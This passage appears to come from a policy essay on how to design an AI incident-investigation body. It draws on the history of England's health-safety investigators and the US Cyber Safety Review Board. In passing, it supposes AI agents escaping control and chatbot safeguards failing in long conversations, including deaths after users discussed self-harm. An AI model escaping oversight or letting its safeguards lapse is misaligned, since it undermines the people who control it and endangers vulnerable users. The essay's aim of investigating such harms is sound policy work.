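| Staff skills | Generalists, with borrowed specialists | Shared model testers; specialists in each branch | Security engineers at the board; uneven skills at the regulators |
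| Clearances | Many staff need them | Only the warning-event branch needs them | Most of the board needs them |
| Openness | One rule for every report | A rule for each branch | Board may withhold secrets; regulators often settle without explaining causes |
| Links with victims | Direct, but families wait behind urgent break-ins | Direct in the everyday branch | Mostly through regulators and courts |
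| Likely failure | The more numerous or more dramatic cases take the staff | A rule written for one branch binds the other | The board is easy to close, and some cases fall between remits |

With separate bodies, neither might investigate a company's general habit of ignoring alarms, even when a chatbot death exposes it. The board would treat the death as a consumer matter, and the consumer regulator would have no reason to compare the company's chat filters with its handling of escaped agents.

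### England's health investigators

In 2017 the British government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) inside an agency of the National Health Service (NHS). The government modelled HSIB on accident investigators in other industries, according to the Department of Health and Social Care fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026). HSIB planned up to 30 national investigations a year, each into a risk that affected many hospitals.

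Ministers soon gave HSIB a second job, investigating individual maternity cases. This work began in April 2018 and covered all of England a year later, according to the *National strategy* of the maternity programme, now called Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations (MNSI). The cases are stillbirths at term, serious brain injuries to babies, and deaths of mothers and babies. They are a fair comparison for everyday harms because each one devastates a single family, and a hospital may not see that its case resembles others elsewhere.

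The maternity programme was much larger. MNSI's 2023–24 annual report gives 6,018 referrals, probably the total since 2018. That would be about 1,000 a year, or more than 30 for each national investigation HSIB had planned, although not every referral led to an investigation.

HSIB came close to the two-branch design because it ran the two programmes separately under one management. The maternity investigators wrote a report on each case for the family and the hospital. They also looked for recurring themes and used them to recommend system-wide changes, as HSIB explained in its last yearly review of the programme. An AI body could do the same with brief investigations of deaths linked to chatbots.

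The law on confidentiality caused the trouble. In 2022 Parliament passed an act that made the national programme an independent body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), and gave it a legal "safe space". HSSIB explains that it must not share evidence from its investigations with outsiders and that regulators and courts cannot use it, though the law allows some exceptions. This protection helps if a nurse has to explain why her ward keeps giving patients the wrong drug, but it is much less suitable for a mother who wants to know what the midwives told investigators about her baby.

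Boyes Turner, a law firm that acts for injured patients, writes that parliamentary committees had accepted that the safe space did not suit maternity cases, and that the act did not provide for HSSIB to investigate them. The firm's clients benefit from disclosure, but the firm's account is consistent with the government's decision to separate the programmes.

Ministers were less sure where to put the maternity programme. In January 2022 Sajid Javid, the health secretary, announced a separate authority to run it for up to five years. Shoosmiths' *Major changes in maternity investigations* (2022) quotes his aim of equipping local NHS organisations to take over the work. In March 2023 the government decided that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and regulates health services, would host the programme instead. Boyes Turner's *HSIB maternity investigations to be taken over by the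 CQC* notes that HSIB gave no reason for dropping the earlier plan. The programme moved to the CQC that October.

HSIB had by then done both kinds of work for five and a half years, so its separation is weak evidence that one organisation cannot do both. The two programmes became incompatible when Parliament wrote a secrecy rule for one that the other could not use, but Parliament could have written a separate rule for each.

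### After the separation

Moving to the Care Quality Commission (CQC) gave the maternity programme (MNSI) stability but not independence. In *Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigation programme now hosted by CQC* (2023), the CQC promised no change to the programme's operations or workforce and more resources from the larger organisation. But the CQC can fine or prosecute the hospitals that MNSI investigates, so hospital staff may wonder who else will hear what they tell investigators. To address this, MNSI has a formal agreement with the rest of the CQC on how they share safety concerns.

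HSSIB had the opposite problem, with full legal independence but little influence. In a committee debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), Caroline Johnson, a Conservative health spokeswoman, said HSSIB had issued 56 recommendations by July 2026. She contrasted this with 1,400 from 30 public inquiries and said HSSIB's budget was much lower than that of a single inquiry. She was praising HSSIB as cheap and selective, but a critic could use the same figure to argue that it had achieved little, and a count of recommendations can't show which of them is right.

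In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), Dr Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC as a distinct branch. She had found that safety investigations in general produced many recommendations and few tangible improvements. The government included the move in its May 2026 Health Bill.

Karin Smyth, the health minister, made a serious case for the move. She told the committee that HSSIB had been isolated, which made it less effective, and that patients already faced more than 70 channels or organisations for giving feedback. The government expected hospitals to take more notice of recommendations from their regulator. It also promised to keep the safe space and to delay the transfer until the CQC, which had well-known problems, had improved.

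Opponents replied that HSSIB would lose the ability to criticise the CQC if it became part of it. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that a unit inside the CQC would find it very difficult to comment on how the CQC managed safety. The CQC also warned of serious conflicts of interest, according to an HSJ report cited in a newsletter by Jeremy Hunt. Hunt, a former health secretary, opposed the merger, but a regulator has little reason to argue against its own expansion. He wanted to fix the neglect of recommendations directly, by requiring a national board to assess each one and carry out those it accepted within six months.

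The merger would also have changed who chose the cases. Johnson told the committee that, according to the government's impact assessment, the health secretary was expected to direct the topics of the "vast majority" of investigations, a power ministers had seldom used. An AI body inside a consumer or security agency could lose control of its caseload in the same way, even if its founding law barred it from assigning blame.

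The government gave up the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported, and the Department of Health and Social Care changed its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's status. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026) reported that the bill was still before the House of Lords in mid-November. The maternity programme remains inside the CQC.

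### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. It had no everyday caseload at all. It completed three reviews and started a fourth:

- **Log4j (2022).** This was a flaw in a piece of free software that programs all over the world contain. The board found that attackers had used it less than many experts had feared.
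- **Lapsus$ (2023).** A loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, had broken into large companies with fairly simple tricks.
- **Microsoft (2024).** Hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials.
- **Salt Typhoon (unfinished).** Hackers linked to China had entered American telephone networks.

The first two come close to what an AI body would call warning events. But Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers reached several federal agencies through a supplier's software, and the board never reviewed it. The board also had no public criteria that outsiders could use to judge such a choice. At the Senate hearing, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, asked for published criteria. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed, and wanted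 the board to review its choices against them regularly. He also thought the board added least when it studied particular attackers' behaviour, which others already did.

The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. Its conclusions, that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, were tougher than one might expect from a voluntary inquiry. It also reported that Microsoft had admitted in November 2023 that its public explanation of the break-in was inaccurate, but had corrected it only the following March, after repeated questions. A board that depends on voluntary cooperation can keep asking, but it can't do much if a company stops answering.

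The board's members were senior officials and people from industry, all with other jobs. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked this way, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate plane crashes. The deputy chair worked at Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so she stood aside from the Microsoft review. Miller reported that his member companies disagreed about industry's role. Some valued what security firms know about attacks, and others feared that competitors would use the board against them. Herr thought a board with no conflicts of interest would know too little to be useful. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to stand aside.

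Subpoena power would have made these conflicts worse, as Wheeler argued when she opposed giving it to the board in its existing form. Homeland Security tried to solve this in a draft law, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have let only the federal members vote on a subpoena. But those members would have included the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the board could have subpoenaed companies but not government agencies, even one that had missed the attack. For AI, that gap would matter whenever a government tester had cleared a model that later failed.

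Congress did not pass the draft. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board's. The board was in the middle of its Salt Typhoon review and never published a report on it.

### Whether one kind of case crowds out the other

Advocates for people already harmed by AI products fear that a catastrophe board would take money and attention away from those harms. They have some reason to, because both kinds of work need the same scarce experts, and a story about rogue agents will usually get more coverage than one about a rejected job applicant.

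Neither history shows much money moving in that direction. The cyber board's outside members were unpaid, so closing it freed almost nothing that a consumer agency could have used. This is a weak test, since a large catastrophe board with a substantial budget might have a different effect. In England, most of the investigations were for individual families, but Parliament gave legal independence to the national body and left the families' investigators inside a regulator. An advocate for victims could fairly call that a less visible form of crowding out. The lesson for an AI law is to give both kinds of investigator the same independence.

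The opposite fear is that a consumer caseload would swamp the body and turn it into a complaints office. The arithmetic is alarming. If the imaginary body with 24 investigators had to give each of 1,000 families a year a brief investigation of 15 days, it would need:

1,000 × 15 = 15,000 days

That is more than three times the 4,800 days it has. It would investigate no escaped agents and still disappoint two-thirds of the families.

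HSIB took on about that many referrals without giving up its national inquiries, probably because the maternity programme had its own staff and a fixed definition of its cases. Hospitals referred births that met the definition, and families with other complaints about their care had to go elsewhere. A complaints office has no such limit. A similar definition for chatbots might cover deaths and serious injuries where records show the person had discussed self-harm with the product.

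But a caseload of this kind is hard to give up once families rely on it. Javid planned for local NHS organisations to take over the maternity work within about five years. In July 2025, more than seven years after the programme began, MNSI was developing a three-year strategy and welcomed the decision to keep it at the CQC. If an AI law promises every bereaved family an investigation, Congress should expect to fund those investigations permanently.

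The English history therefore supports the worry about swamping more strongly than the cyber board's history supports the worry about neglecting victims. It suggests a separate budget and a narrow definition as the remedy, and HSIB had both as a single organisation.

A body that handles only rare events also meets few members of the public, so a hostile government may find it easy to remove. The cyber board rested on a president's order, so a memo was enough to empty it. HSSIB rests on an act of Parliament, and the government had to defend its abolition in public for months before giving up. The Chemical Safety Board has survived repeated attempts to close it because Congress controls its funding. Legal status seems to have mattered more than caseload in all three cases, though HSSIB also had the support of doctors, charities and MPs from several parties. Even Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative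 MP who defended HSSIB, called it "very small" and said it had lacked the time and money to have a big impact, as quoted in Bangla Mirror's *Risk of patient safety 'bonfire' with Health Bill changes, Lib Dems say* (2026).

### Two branches with different rules

Both histories support having two branches within one independent body, provided the law gives each branch its own confidentiality rules. The everyday branch would give a family its relative's full conversations and the body's whole analysis. The warning-event branch would keep interviews confidential and add a secret annex to some reports. Only its staff would need security clearances.

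The branches would share model-testing staff and computers, and they would need a rule for sharing findings. If a chatbot inquiry revealed that safeguards failed in long conversations, the testers could tell the other branch about the fault and how to reproduce it, but withhold the family's transcripts. If an engineer told the warning-event branch in confidence that managers had ignored safety alerts, that branch should keep her statement to itself but could tell the other which company records to request. The agreement between MNSI and the CQC is a precedent, though sharing information would be easier for an AI body because neither branch could punish anyone.

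Under this design, the heads of the two branches would compete for the shared testers, and someone would have to decide which branch took a case that belonged to both. A single director could settle such disputes and publish the reasons. A body with only eight or ten investigators would do better to keep one list of cases and apply two sets of confidentiality rules, then divide its staff into branches if Congress gave it more money.

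Existing regulators should keep the cases they handle well, such as New York's inquiry into Apple Card. A two-branch body would add little to such cases unless the same model served lenders in many states. Harms from hiring software and deaths linked to chatbots are better candidates for its everyday branch, because no regulator clearly has both the duty and the means to explain them.
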